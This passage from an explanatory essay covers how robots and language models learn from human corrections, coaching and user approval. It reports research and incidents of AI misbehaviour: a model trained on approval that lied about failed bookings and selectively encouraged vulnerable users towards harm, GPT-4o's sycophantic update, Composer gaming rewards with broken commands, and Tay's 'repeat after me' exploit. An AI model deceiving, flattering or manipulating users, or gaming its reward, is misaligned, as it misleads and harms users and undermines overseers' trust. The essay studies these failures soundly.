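The formula gives a ceiling for the worst possible task, and many tasks are kinder. If a mistake does no lasting harm, the same learner should make about one in 100 steps. Ross and colleagues also cite an intermediate example from Matti Kääriäinen, whose sums fit a robot that has to fold dough left and right in turn and takes its cue from its own last fold. Each slip puts all the later folds on the wrong side, until another slip happens to put them right. The expected number of wrong folds is

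T/2 + 1/2 − [1 − (1 − 2ε)^(T+1)] / (4ε),

which comes to about 29 in 100 when the robot slips once in a hundred folds.

### Correcting the learner where it goes wrong

Ross and colleagues' remedy, called DAgger (short for "dataset aggregation"), is to ask the expert what to do in the situations the learner ends up in.

1. Train a first version of the learner on the expert's demonstrations.
2. Let the learner act, and record the situations it reaches, including ones the expert would never have got into.
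3. Have the expert give the right action for each of those situations.
4. Add the answers to all the earlier data and train again.
5. Repeat from step 2, and at the end keep the version that does best in a test.

The error rate ε is now measured in the situations the learner itself reaches. The extra cost is then at most *u*Tε, where *u* is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If recovering from an error adds the equivalent of two steps to the total cost, the limit is 2 × 100 × 0.01 = 2, compared with 100 for copying.

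The comparison assumes that the robot's mistakes can be put right, but if it drops a tray of glasses, even the best waiter cannot take over and recover. In the worst tasks, *u* grows with T, and correction then offers no better guarantee than copying. Keeping ε at 0.01 is also harder with correction, because the learner gets into more varied situations than the expert does. The full theorem adds a constant to the upper bound. It also assumes unlimited attempts in every round and a simpler type of training problem than that of large neural networks. Both numbers are upper bounds, so they do not mean that corrected robots make one-fiftieth as many mistakes.

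DAgger makes teaching a two-way exchange, because the learner's behaviour determines which situations the expert has to give advice about. The expert doesn't have to be human. When Ross and colleagues tested the method on two video games, a person taught the learner to steer in a racing game, and a planning program taught it to play Super Mario Bros. The method's guarantee depends on advice about the situations the learner encounters, and it holds whether that advice comes from a person or a program.

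People find some of this advice hard to give. A chef watching a video of a robot folding dough can say that it pressed too hard, but would struggle to say by how much. In a variant called HG-DAgger, the person watches the robot work and takes over the controls when it goes wrong.

### Correction combined with practice

A robot that only imitates its teacher's corrections has no way to become better than the teacher. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, therefore combined corrections with trial and error. An operator first gives 20 to 30 demonstrations. A separate network, trained on examples, detects from camera images whether the task is done, and the robot receives a reward only for success. The robot then practises while the operator watches, holding a device like a computer mouse that moves in three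 dimensions. When the robot gets stuck or is about to do something irreversible, the operator uses the device to steer it out of trouble, then returns control to the robot. The robot learns from these corrections and from its own attempts, and its behaviour changes during the same session.

The table gives results for five of the tasks, with 100 test trials each. The imitation column shows robots that learned only by copying, with the same number of practice episodes and a comparable number of corrections. For flipping an object in a pan, they copied 200 demonstrations instead.

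| Task | Hours of training | Success with imitation | Success with practice and human help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clipping a cable into place | 1.25 | 95% | 100% |
| Inserting a memory card | 1.5 | 29% | 100% |
| Fitting a car dashboard panel with two arms | 2 | 41% | 100% |
| Threading a timing belt over pulleys | 6 | 2% | 100% |
| Flipping an object in a pan | 1 | 46% | 100% |

The hours include time for computation and resetting the equipment, so the operator spent only some of them making corrections, though someone had to supervise. The operator also responded to changes in the learner, intervening less as training went on and eventually not at all.

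When Luo and colleagues removed both demonstrations and corrections from three of the tasks, the robot never succeeded at any of them. With 200 demonstrations but no corrections, it succeeded in 48% of the memory card trials, none of the dashboard trials and all of the object-flipping trials. In another task, the robot learned to knock a block out of a Jenga tower with a whip, also without corrections, because the whip moves too fast for a person to intervene usefully. Corrections seem to matter most when a person has time to get the robot out of a bad position.

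These were laboratory tasks with a clear finish, and each robot learned only one of them. The US company Physical Intelligence has applied a similar combination to a general-purpose robot model, π∗0.6. The company says it is not hard to get a robot to succeed half of the time with demonstrations alone, but very hard to get it to succeed every time. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) describe the company's method, called Recap, in *π∗0.6*.

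The robot attempts a task, and people judge whether each attempt succeeded. In some attempts, an operator takes over to correct mistakes. A second network then learns to estimate how many steps remain before the task is done. If the estimate falls from 200 steps to 120 after 50 steps, the robot has saved 30 steps (200 − 50 − 120). When the saving exceeds a threshold for the task, the software labels the action "Advantage: positive", and otherwise "Advantage: negative". Human corrections always get the positive label. The main network trains on all the attempts, good and bad, together with their labels. When the robot is at work, the network always receives the positive label, so it can learn from clumsy attempts without repeating them.

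In the company's own tests, π∗0.6 succeeded in at least about 90% of attempts at folding T-shirts and shorts, making espresso and assembling cardboard boxes. It did less well with more varied laundry, which the company tested with a button-up shirt. For espresso and varied laundry, practice more than doubled successes per hour and roughly halved the failures. The company also says it ran the robot for 13 hours making espresso. It is sensible to wait for outside tests before relying on these figures. *Vision Language Action (VLA) Models for Unmanned Aerial Robotics and Bimanual Manipulation* (2026) notes that nobody had independently reproduced the home results of π0.5, an earlier model from the company.

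The amount of correction varied greatly between tasks. For the boxes, each of two rounds used 600 attempts without help and 360 in which an operator could step in. If each of those 360 had lasted ten minutes, the limit in the tests, the operators would have spent 60 hours a round on them. For T-shirts and shorts, the robot practiced without corrections, and its successes per hour still rose 50% above the level it had reached from demonstrations. Amin and colleagues say that corrections help with large mistakes but cannot improve subtler things such as speed, partly because taking over interrupts the robot and even experts do so inconsistently.

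### Coaching in words

*π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) presents Physical Intelligence's next model, which people can coach with verbal instructions such as "now close the drawer". Almost anyone can give these instructions, whereas steering a robot takes equipment and training. The company says that when it asked the model to cook a sweet potato in an air fryer, the model made a few false starts and did part of the task, but it did much better when a person talked it through the steps. According to The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included*, such sessions can also train the part of the system that chooses the steps, after which the robot does the task alone.

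Spoken coaching can tell a robot which step to take next, but it works only if the robot can already carry out each step. *CoachSI* (Tao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured what verbal instructions contribute, using simulated kitchens and an AI model as the coach. The coach examined the camera images, chose the next unfinished step from a prepared list and gave it to the robot as an instruction, but never controlled the robot's movements.

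Tao and colleagues collected 500 moments at which a robot had stalled in a long task, sometimes before completing any part of it. Naming the right next step made the robot 4.6 times as likely to complete that step within a set time, raising the rate by 10.5 percentage points, from about 3% to about 13%. Rewording the original request made little difference, and naming a wrong step made the robot less likely to finish the task, so the content of the advice mattered. Tao and colleagues conclude that the robot had the skill and only needed to be told the next step. Their figures support this for a minority of the stalls, because in most cases the robot was told the right step and still did not complete it in time.

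The researchers then trained the robot on the attempts that had succeeded with coaching and tested it without a coach on 18 long tasks in new kitchens.

| Extra training | Success without a coach |
|---|---|
| None | 47.4% |
| Human demonstrations | 49.4% |
| The robot's own unaided successes | 51.9% |
| Successes coached from camera images | 56.8% |
| Successes coached from a description of the simulated scene | 59.3% |

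With the same amount of extra data, the robot learned more from coached practice than from further human demonstrations. When the robot had no extra training, keeping the coach during the test lowered overall success to 41.9%. The coach rescued 28.7% of the attempts that the robot would have failed alone, but it must have spoiled many that would otherwise have succeeded, so a good coach apparently also needs to recognize when not to intervene. The study also suggests that the coach need not be human, at least when the lesson is the order of steps in a household task, which people have described in writing many times.

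Preferences are harder to find in writing, so the person coaching has information that texts may lack. In *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026), people watched a simulated robot and corrected it in words as its surroundings changed. The paper reports that the method had learned what each user wanted by the end of the sequence. A physical arm that had not taken part in these exchanges later learned from a record of the corrections, combined with experts' demonstrations. The participants watched a simulation for their own safety, because some of the rival methods made the arm move erratically.

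*A Few Words Go a Long Way* (2026) describes an experiment that tests whether one correction can help with several tasks. A participant sees a robot fail to place a cup upright on a table and says something like "grasp the cup from the top". The system saves this advice in a skill file and may be able to reuse it later when placing a box upright on a shelf. Turning the corrections and the file on and off separately makes it possible to distinguish the help a person gives in the moment from the help that carries over to later tasks.

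Most of these teachers were researchers, trained operators or study participants working under supervision, and teaching in households will be less orderly. *Longitudinal Robot Learning from Demonstration with Care Providers in a Home Environment* (2026) describes a planned study in which people with no background in robotics or computer science will teach a robot household tasks over three visits. They will receive automated training and feedback, and the study aims to find out what still goes wrong.

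### Homes without a teacher

In September 2026 the robot company Figure reported that its humanoid had tidied living rooms, folded towels and made beds in 30 homes it had never been in, without any coaching there. Figure said the robot completed the whole task in 56% of trials, compared with 9% for a version that had not been pretrained on the company's recordings of human behaviour. Gulf News' *Robot walks into 30 stranger homes* notes that the company's account had not been through independent peer review. Market Business News' *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* explains that both versions had been trained for these particular tasks elsewhere.

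Robots can also practice without a teacher. *Robot Self-Improvement via Human-Video Dynamics Models* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used videos of people to train models that predict an action's outcome and how close the robot is to success. When the robot failed, these models generated a better action for it to learn from. Its success rate on seven real-world tasks rose from 40% to 81% with no human intervention. *HomeBody* (Huh, Gu and colleagues, 2026) connected the general-purpose model GPT Astra to a humanoid's ready-made skills, such as walking, picking things up and opening drawers. Without additional training, the robot tidied a kitchen it had not seen before.

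People supplied the recordings, but none of this is learning through social interaction. The evidence weakens the claim that robots need live human teachers for the physical side of housework. It is less informative about the social side, because clearing away a carton of spoiled milk is correct in nearly every home. Someone who saves the cartons for seedlings would have to tell the robot.

### A team's unwritten practices

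Programming teams have customs of this sort, and learning them doesn't require hands. One team may want every change kept small, while another may not want people to tidy its old code when they are fixing something else. New members often learn a custom when a colleague reviews their work and objects. The reviewer may never have put the custom into words before seeing someone break it.

A review comment resembles a DAgger correction because it concerns a situation that the learner's own choices produced. Unlike a correction made by taking the controls, it usually also includes a reason. An AI model that writes code could receive such comments in two ways. If its developer trains it on everyone's reactions together, as Cursor does with Composer, customs that differ between teams will tend to cancel out. If the software saves each comment in a file for that team, much like the skill file for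 the cup, it preserves the custom as long as the reviewer has stated it fully. "Keep changes small" is easy to save, but learning when a large change is justified may take many reviews, including some in which the model asks and the reviewer changes her mind.

### The puppeteer and the partner

A sceptic may object that the people in most of these experiments are not social partners, but operators of machinery that records their movements. This is true of Flores, who steers robot arms to pour from a coffee pot, making recordings that a company buys by the hour. While he steers, the arms do nothing of their own that he could respond to, and he would pour the same way if the recording went to a different robot.

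The objection is weaker once the robot acts for itself and the person reacts. The test used in the table is whether the learner's actions change what the other party does next.

| Method | What the person does | Is there an exchange? |
|---|---|---|
| Copying demonstrations | Steers the robot through the task | No |
| Pretraining on recordings of human behaviour | Goes about ordinary tasks | No |
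| DAgger with a human expert | Gives the right action for situations the learner reached | Yes, after each attempt |
| Practice with corrections (Luo and colleagues) | Takes over when the robot goes wrong | Yes, and the robot changes within the session |
| Recap (Amin and colleagues) | Judges attempts and sometimes takes over | Yes, but the robot changes only between rounds |
| Spoken coaching of π0.7 | Names the next step while watching | Yes, immediately |
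| CoachSI (Tao and colleagues) | Nothing during the coaching | Only between two machines |

A robot can pass this test without any representation of the person teaching it. Luo's operator understands what the robot is trying to do, but the robot treats the operator's interventions only as further examples of useful movement. An apprentice would wonder why the chef had stepped in. The difference hardly matters for inserting a memory card, because the slot determines whether the card fits. It would matter if the robot had to work out which of the operator's habits were necessary and which were personal.

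What a robot learns also depends on who teaches it. 1X, which is taking orders for its home robot NEO, says owners will be able to schedule an expert to supervise unfamiliar tasks remotely, according to Market Business News. The expert would react to what the robot does, so these sessions could involve real interaction. But a robot that learned from them would learn how an employee folds towels, and the family would still have to teach it how they fold their own.

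People can teach a robot a standard by judging its results, without taking the controls. In one of Physical Intelligence's tests, a shirt counted as folded only if the collar ended up centred and facing upwards. The robot had often left it facing down. After two rounds of 600 attempts, in which people judged the results but nobody corrected its movements, it got the collar right 97% of the time. This is a social standard in a small way, because it comes from people's preferences and not from the fabric. The researchers set this standard before the robot began, and it stayed the same. Restaurant customers and other road users change what they will accept, and a robot that no longer receives their judgements will keep following the old standard.

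## Whether lessons from users last, and what users teach

A robot that keeps receiving its customers' judgements still has to retain what they teach it. How long a lesson lasts depends on where the software stores it. A correction that exists only in the model's context disappears when the conversation ends. A stored note survives, but it is only a summary. The software may reduce a chef's ten-minute explanation of why one torn loaf was worse than another to "be gentler with dough". The note also helps only if the software retrieves it at the right moment. A change to the model's weights needs no retrieval and can preserve things nobody put into words, but it may damage something the model learned earlier.

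### Which systems learn from their users

Developers usually improve a model with paid annotations or simulated environments. After release, the model is used for many kinds of real tasks but "gains nothing from these interactions", according to *Online Experiential Learning for Language Models* (2026). The paper proposes a cycle in which the developer draws lessons from these interactions, trains them into the model's weights and releases the improved model.

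Some commercial systems already learn from users. ChatGPT does so by keeping notes, though in OpenAI's own tests it still failed to follow many of its users' preferences. *Learning on the Job* (2026) tests the same approach with Mistral Large and Claude Sonnet 5 as agents, without changing their weights. An agent gets no feedback during a task. Afterwards, it may learn only that the result was accepted, as when a customer confirms that a problem is solved, or it may receive the full sequence of correct actions after a failure, which few customers would supply.

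Cursor frequently updates the weights of its programming model, Composer, based on the reactions of real programmers. It uses real programmers because it considers a computer much easier to simulate than the person using it. According to a summary on the news site daily.dev, the model's response time fell by 10.3%. This figure compares an updated model with an earlier one. To measure retention, Cursor would have to check whether a habit users taught in one month remained after hundreds of further updates.

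Companies also train later models on chats that users let them keep, but a user cannot tell whether a correction made in one of those chats had any effect.

### How a new lesson can damage an old one

A neural network keeps its skills in shared weights, so adjusting them for one lesson can disturb another. Suppose the kitchen robot sets how loudly it calls "behind" by adding two weights. One counts whenever a cook is in the way, and the other counts only in the evening. The robot first trains in the evenings, always with a cook in the way, and the right volume is 1. Training raises both weights equally, to 0.5 each. One morning, when only the first weight counts, the robot calls at half volume and a cook corrects it. Training raises the first weight to 1. That evening the two weights add up to 1.5, so the robot calls too loudly.

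Training on morning and evening examples together would have produced weights of 1 and 0, which suit both times of day. Researchers call the problem catastrophic forgetting, and they counter it by replaying old examples alongside new ones or by penalising changes to the weights that mattered most for earlier tasks.

Kongsilp (2026), in *Learning through Discernment*, followed small language models that learned from their own work every night, some for a simulated year. The models had 0.6 or 1.7 billion parameters, few enough to run on a phone, and most worked as shopping assistants.

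1. By day the model attempts 30 shopping tasks, and a simulated user reacts to each attempt in words.
2. A judge decides which attempts the model should learn from.
3. At night, training adjusts a small set of added weights on the accepted attempts, replaying recent ones, while the original weights stay fixed.
4. The model takes an exam on 50 tasks that it never trains on, scored from 0 to 100.

The models began at about 13 to 15 points. What happened next depended on the judge.

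| Who judged the attempts | Day 14 | Last exam |
|---|---|---|
| The true outcome (one run) | 64 | 61 on day 365 |
| The model itself, after hearing the user (five runs) | 15 | 5 on day 365 |
| The true outcome (five runs) | 63 | 62 on day 60 |
| A separate model that read the user's reaction and waited for a clear verdict (five runs) | 45 | 15 on day 60 |

Lessons can therefore last for a year of nightly updates if they are correct and keep coming. The model that judged itself rose to 52 in the first week, then lost the whole gain. Kongsilp tried four designs for the added weights, some meant to protect earlier learning, and the scores fell with all four. Bad lessons are therefore a more likely cause than overwriting, since self-judging models accepted many of their own failures.

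The last row is harder to explain. One of its five runs collapsed on the first night. The other four fell from between 53 and 60 on day 14 to between 9 and 22 on day 60, although at least 90% of their lessons were correct. They accepted about two lessons a day, compared with about 20 when lessons were judged by the true outcome. Kongsilp leaves the cause open because models in an earlier experiment learned from even fewer lessons and kept their gains, at least for two weeks.

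Learning mostly from one kind of task also appeared to weaken performance on others in a second set of tasks, where the models served simulated customers of an airline and a shop. About three quarters of the correct lessons came from the airline. After 30 days, the larger model's score had risen from 28% to 35% on airline tasks but fallen from 11% to 6% on retail tasks and from 32% to 10% on telecom support, which it never practised. The tests were short, so only the drop in telecom support is clearly more than noise.

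In the shopping results, the models mostly learned a very simple lesson, to buy something. They made a purchase in only 19% of exam tasks before training and in 99% after two weeks of feedback based on the true outcome, but their purchases matched the requests no better than before. A large model that replays more varied examples might also forget less, and Kongsilp's users were simulated.

### From a complaint to a training signal

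Users often correct chatbots in real conversations. Jin and colleagues had GPT-4o classify the user messages in a million ChatGPT conversations. Users asked for another attempt and gave some feedback in 26.5% of all messages, and in 83% of those after the fifth turn. They expressed praise or satisfaction in only 1.25% of all messages.

One of the two methods that Jin and colleagues developed turns such a message into training data in five steps.

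1. A model picks out the follow-ups that contain feedback, such as "could you provide more details?"
2. The model in training rewrites the unsatisfactory answer in the light of the follow-up.
3. The rewrite and the original become a pair, with the rewrite marked as better.
4. A reward model scores both, taking into account a summary of what this user has wanted in the past. The software discards the pair if the rewrite scores lower, and a further filter removes pairs of poor quality.
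5. Training makes the rewrite more probable relative to the original.

The last step uses direct preference optimisation, which does without rounds of new answers and scores. It raises the quantity

P = σ( β × [ log( π(rewrite) / π₀(rewrite) ) − log( π(original) / π₀(original) ) ] ),

where π is the probability the model now gives an answer, π₀ is the probability it gave before training, β sets the strength of the effect, and σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^−z). Both probabilities take the conversation and the user's summary as given. At the start the two ratios are 1 and P is 0.5. If β is 1 and training doubles the probability of the rewrite while halving that of the original, P rises to 0.8.

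To show what the user's words contributed, Jin and colleagues trained another copy of the model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, on answers it had regenerated without seeing its first answer or the user's comment. A judge model compared each version's answers with ChatGPT's original ones on conversations set aside from 100 users. AlpacaEval 2.0, a standard test, uses no information about individual users.

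| Version | Preferred to ChatGPT's answer | AlpacaEval 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 32.5% | 20.9% |
| Trained on answers regenerated without the comment | 46.3% | 34.7% |
| Trained on rewrites guided by the comment | 52.0% | 35.2% |

Most of the improvement, 13.8 of 19.5 points, came without the users' comments. The comments added 5.7 points on real users' requests and almost nothing on AlpacaEval, so the model mainly learned from them how to serve people like those who had complained. Ten human raters preferred the trained model to the untrained one 72.6% of the time.

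Filtering made more difference than the comments did. The method gained 23.4 points on users' requests with the filter but only 2.5 without it, because some users had given harmful feedback or contradicted their own earlier requests. But the filter is itself a model with a built-in standard for good answers, so in practice the developer decides, through the filter, which complaints count as lessons.

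### Tay

In March 2016 Microsoft released Tay, a Twitter chatbot that imitated the conversational style of a 19-year-old woman. *TayTweets with Trolls*, from the Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard, explains that Tay used people's replies to refine its model of conversation. Its safeguards against abusive users soon failed, users got it to post racist and sexist remarks, and Microsoft withdrew it.

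Some of Tay's posts involved no learning, although people often cite it as a machine that learned bigotry from its users. The Johns Hopkins News-Letter (2016) reports that anyone could tweet "repeat after me" at the bot and it would post the message that followed. Peter Lee, a Microsoft vice president, wrote that the company had prepared for many kinds of abuse but had made "a critical oversight for this specific attack". Repeating a message requires no change to the model, and it is unclear how many of the other posts came from anything Tay had learned. The episode is better evidence about users than about learning, because it suggests that strangers who owe a machine nothing may teach it things for fun that they would never teach a child.

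### The update that flattered people

Nine years later, OpenAI had the opposite problem, from users who meant no harm. On 24 and 25 April 2025, it released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing it on 28 April.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes user ratings as one likely contributor to ChatGPT's flattery. The company had combined several changes that each looked beneficial alone, including an additional reward based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery, and that user ratings probably amplified the shift because people sometimes favour agreeable answers. It also found cases in which a user's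 stored memory made the flattery worse, but no evidence that memory does so in general.

Users' approval misled OpenAI a second time when it decided whether to release the update. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off. But the automated tests, none of which measured flattery, looked good, and the small group of users who had tried the model liked it. OpenAI sided with the users and released the update. In its first statement, copied to its community forum as *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), it admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

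This is a company's account of its own mistake, and it includes no measurement of how much each change contributed. But it describes a real product with real users, which the more alarming experiments lack.

### Learning whom to manipulate

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained models only on simulated users' approval. A language model played the users and rated the replies. Training then made highly rated replies more likely and poorly rated ones less likely, and the cycle repeated with the updated model. The main model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, had already had safety training and at first behaved well in nearly all the simulated situations.

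Within a few rounds, the AI system had learned to give answers that earned approval. When a booking tool failed, it told users their booking had succeeded. It agreed with users' political opinions, however extreme. It encouraged users tempted by drugs or violence if they would rate encouragement highly.

Few real people would reward such encouragement, so Williams and colleagues reduced the share of susceptible users to 2%. The model learned to recognise the susceptible users from their background and behaved properly with everyone else. To see why so few are enough, suppose 80% of ordinary users approve of honest advice and 10% approve of harmful encouragement, while 30% of susceptible users approve of the advice and 90% approve of the encouragement.

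| What the model does | Average approval |
|---|---|
| Gives everyone honest advice | 79.0% |
| Encourages everyone | 11.6% |
| Encourages only the susceptible 2% | 80.2% |

Targeting scores 1.2 points higher, so training for approval would favor it even though the gain is small. A model that targets users also looks almost the same as an honest one on average. Consistent with this, when 2% of users were susceptible, the trained model scored no worse than the original on standard tests of flattery and toxicity.

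Williams and colleagues tried to prevent the harmful behaviour, with disappointing results. It persisted even when safety examples made up to three quarters of the training data. Using a second model to veto harmful conversations helped in some settings. In the booking task, the veto stopped the model from falsely claiming that bookings had succeeded, but the model began talking users out of travelling, which the veto often missed.

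Williams and colleagues simulated all their user feedback and acknowledge that it is unrealistic for most people. They cite a study by Wen and others from the same year, in which training on human ratings led models to mislead the human evaluators. That study used lower-stakes tasks, such as factual and coding questions. OpenAI's experience in 2025 showed that ratings from ordinary users can push a widely used model, GPT-4o, towards flattery, though nobody has reported that it targeted vulnerable users.

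### What approval leaves out

In all these cases, training raises the probability of whatever earns approval, which is usually but not always the right thing to do. One reason for the mismatch is that users want to hear something pleasant, and Kongsilp's simulated users show two others.

The first is politeness. One user asked for men's loafers under $60. The assistant bought nothing, but the user replied, "thank you so much for trying to help me!" and left. The model that interpreted users' reactions classified this as full approval, so the assistant learned from the failed attempt as if it had succeeded. In seven of 20 runs across three experiments, the assistant learned from a failed attempt on the first night, and six of those seven runs ended with a score of 3 or less. Of the other 13, only one ended below 28, and in that run the assistant had never learned anything.

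The second is the customers' ignorance. In the customer service tasks, customers could not see the company's database, so they sincerely thanked the agent even after it had charged the wrong card or broken a rule. Kongsilp's third and most careful reader of reactions correctly judged that these customers were satisfied, yet 80% of the conversations it accepted were failures. More skill at reading people would not have helped, because the customers did not know the agent had failed.

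Both matter for the kitchen. A diner who says "lovely, thank you" about a heavy loaf may be sparing the waiter's feelings, and a diner who praises the soup can't know that the robot skipped a hygiene check. The head chef's criticism is more useful because she can see the dough and isn't trying to be polite.

A learner can also go without approval because it avoids being judged. At one stage, Composer learned to avoid negative rewards by sending broken commands. It also learned to ask the needless questions described earlier.

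### Teachers who disagree

Even sincere and well-informed users want different things. Among 5,000 users whose histories Jin and colleagues summarised, 60% preferred expert-level answers and 24% preferred ones a beginner could follow. Half wanted full answers, and 36% wanted short ones. A single model serving everyone tends to follow the more common preference. OpenAI acknowledges in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that with 500 million people using ChatGPT every week, "a single default can't capture every preference".

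Learning from a variety of users has advantages, though. A model trained on conversations with 1,268 users did better than one trained on the same amount of data from ten, even though the ten had much fuller histories. To tailor responses to individuals, Jin and colleagues gave the model a summary of each user's preferences. This raised their trained model's personalisation score from 54.6% to 62.5% and lowered its score for following instructions by one point.

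Kleine Buening and colleagues show that, under idealised assumptions, their method of learning from users' replies trains a model towards whatever the person in the conversation would reward. That is the right aim for the length of an answer but the wrong one for a social norm, because norms often protect somebody who is not in the conversation. If a cook tells the robot to clear Ana's station while she is out and then praises it, the robot has pleased the cook but broken the kitchen's rule. Keeping separate notes for each cook would make this worse, because the robot would follow the rule about Ana's knives only when Ana was giving the orders.

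Somebody therefore has to decide whose corrections count. In his 2024 paper, Collins quotes OpenAI's aim of giving GPT-4 default behaviour that reflects "a wide swath of users' values" and asks who chooses those users. As far as he can see, the wealthy founders of AI companies do. He considers this politically irresponsible even if their choices are good, because the next owner may choose differently.

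### Machines that teach people

Collins worries more about influence in the other direction. If people rely on models for what they read and write, he argues, the question will become "how the machines socialise us". People are shaped by the groups they grow up and work in. In his view, once machine-written text fills those groups' conversations, the boundaries between groups wear away, and people drift without noticing towards having either no values or the values of whoever controls the machines. He finds this more frightening than enslavement by a superior intelligence, because slaves know they are enslaved and can revolt.

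Collins's argument is a forecast supported by a comparison with social media. Collins did not measure anyone's language or values before and after they used a model. People have also absorbed a good deal from newspapers and television while still belonging to groups. Unlike these media, a chatbot answers each person individually, and if it learns from approval, it can detect what each of them will accept.

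Wen and colleagues provide some measured evidence that people adopt a model's judgements. Their evaluators were more inclined to accept wrong answers from a model trained on human ratings. But they were accepting an answer to one question in an experiment, which does not show that they kept the belief, let alone that they changed their moral standards or way of talking. Williams and colleagues' model nudged simulated users into harmful actions, but this is not evidence about people, because another language model determined how easily those users gave in.

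The spread of wording is difficult to study because people and AI systems pick up words from each other. Collins typed a few sentences about an invented country called "typlop grubston", and his word processor soon began completing the name for him. He remarked that if his paper entered the training data of other systems, the phrase might slightly affect everyone's predictive text. Someone who then used it could have got it from Collins or from a machine. Counting how often a word appears before and after chatbots became popular doesn't show whether people borrowed the word from a chatbot, pasted in a chatbot's text, or would have started using the word anyway. Researchers could separate these cases better by tracking the same people's unaided speech over time, with some of them using a model and others not.

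### Closing the door to users, or leaving it open

Collins thinks socialisation works best when it is narrow, as in families and research groups, which restrict whom a newcomer hears. He speculates that a small child gets its first idea of truth from carers who call the same object by the same name every time, and that a child who heard "rattle" one day and "dog" the next would never learn to name anything. On this view, a model that learned from every user would be like the second child. Kongsilp's results are also a reason for caution, especially early on, when a single bad lesson may be most of what the model has to learn from.

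But Collins also considers the ability to keep up with a changing society one of the great advantages of neural networks over older, hand-written programs. In early 2024 he was puzzled that ChatGPT's makers had given this up by ending its training at 2021 and letting it forget each conversation. A model that is no longer updated keeps applying the manners of the year its training stopped.

Developers can keep up with changing norms by training a new model on newer text, without ratings from users. This should work for changes that people write about, such as a new form of address. It will not pick up changes that go unwritten, such as when the cooks in a kitchen stop minding who takes a second helping.

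Limiting how far a lesson spreads is more promising. A note in one kitchen's memory affects only that kitchen, and the cooks can read and delete it, whereas a change to a shared model's weights affects every kitchen and nobody can read it. Keeping lessons local does little, however, for a person whose own chatbot has learned to tell them what they like to hear. For changes to the weights, a developer can require clear verdicts from people who were able to see the result. Kongsilp's most careful judge came close to this in the shop, where users knew what they had been sold, but it passed over about nine in ten of the model's successes because nobody had said clearly enough that they were good. Such a rule would probably miss even more of the changes in a norm, since people seldom say that they have stopped minding something.

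## How to test whether a machine has learned from people

A chatbot that uses a group's slang correctly may have picked it up from members who corrected it, from workers who rated its answers, or from an old web forum. Its messages would look the same in each case. Testing whether a machine has learned from people therefore requires tracing where an ability came from. The Turing test, the best-known test of machines, is not designed to do this.

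### Passing for human

In the Turing test, an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Jones and Bergen released the first results of their version in 2025 and published the most thorough version so far in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (2026). They recruited 126 students and 158 paid online workers. Each played eight rounds, half as the interrogator and half as the human. The interrogator chatted with both parties side by side for up to five minutes and then decided which one was human.

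Jones and Bergen gave some of the language models only background information and an instruction to convince the interrogator that they were human. They told others to also play an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. They included ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that follows hand-written rules, to check that interrogators could spot a weak opponent. In a follow-up with 205 online workers, conversations lasted 15 minutes and GPT-5 replaced GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had withdrawn.

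| System | Chosen as the human, 5 minutes | Chosen as the human, 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 73% | |
| GPT-5 with persona | | 59% |
| Llama 3.1 with persona | 56% | 56% |
| Llama 3.1 without persona | 38% | |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 36% | |
| ELIZA | 23% | 17% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 21% | |

The models with a persona passed because interrogators judged them to be the human at least half the time, the rate expected from guessing. But the scores are weak evidence of how the models learned. ELIZA, which did not learn from people, was still chosen over a real person in almost a quarter of the short games, sometimes because interrogators thought an AI system would not be so rude. GPT-4.5 had the same weights with and without the persona, so written instructions alone doubled its success rate. UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* quotes Bergen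 as saying that the models can appear human-like but may be less able "to figure out what it would take to appear human-like".

The instructions must have drawn on abilities that GPT-4.5 already had. It could have acquired them from text, from human raters or from both, and we cannot tell which from any transcript of a five-minute chat.

The interrogators' questions didn't help with this either. They made small talk in 61% of the games. Questions about human experiences were among the least effective, probably because, as Jones and Bergen point out, people have written so much about being in love or feeling the wind on their faces. Interrogators did best when they typed something strange or told the other party to ignore its instructions, which may expose a machine but doesn't show what anyone taught it.

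The cognitive scientist Robert French argued in *Peeking behind the screen* that the Turing test was too hard, because only a physical, social and behavioural "carbon copy" of a human being could pass. If he had been right, a pass would have been excellent evidence of a human-like upbringing. But GPT-4.5 passed without being such a copy, so his argument fails at least for short conversations with lay interrogators. French later recommended, in *Moving beyond the Turing Test* (2012), building computers that interact with people instead of imitating them.

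### The inspector of schools

Turing had described a more suitable examiner in the 1948 report, two years before he published his test. He hoped to simulate an unorganised machine on an electronic computer and program the "teaching policies" into the same computer. He would leave the system running for a good while, then break in as a kind of "inspector of schools" to see what progress it had made.

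An interrogator questions a finished machine, whereas Turing's inspector would know how the machine had started and what the school had taught it, so he could look for a change that matched the lessons. In this school, though, the teacher would also have been a program, as in the BabyLM experiments. The inspector would also have needed a second machine for comparison, one that had run for just as long without lessons, since a machine can improve through practice alone.

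### Collins's Imitation Game

Harry Collins's Imitation Game is a Turing test in which all the participants are people. A judge from a particular social group questions two respondents, one a member of that group and the other a pretender who tries to answer as a member would. The judge may ask anything, sees both typed answers and decides who is the real member. Times Higher Education's *The imitation game* traces the method to an old parlour game that also inspired Turing, and gives examples of what it can investigate, such as whether atheists can pass for Christians. According to Cardiff University's *The Imitation Game* (2016), a European grant of about €2.26 million funded a project from 2011 to 2016 that used the method to compare societies.

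The choice of group matters because some memberships are easy to fake. Collins distinguishes a group, whose members share tacit knowledge, from a set of people who merely have something in common. Anyone can pass for a person with brown hair by lying about it, but it is much harder to convince a physicist that you are one too.

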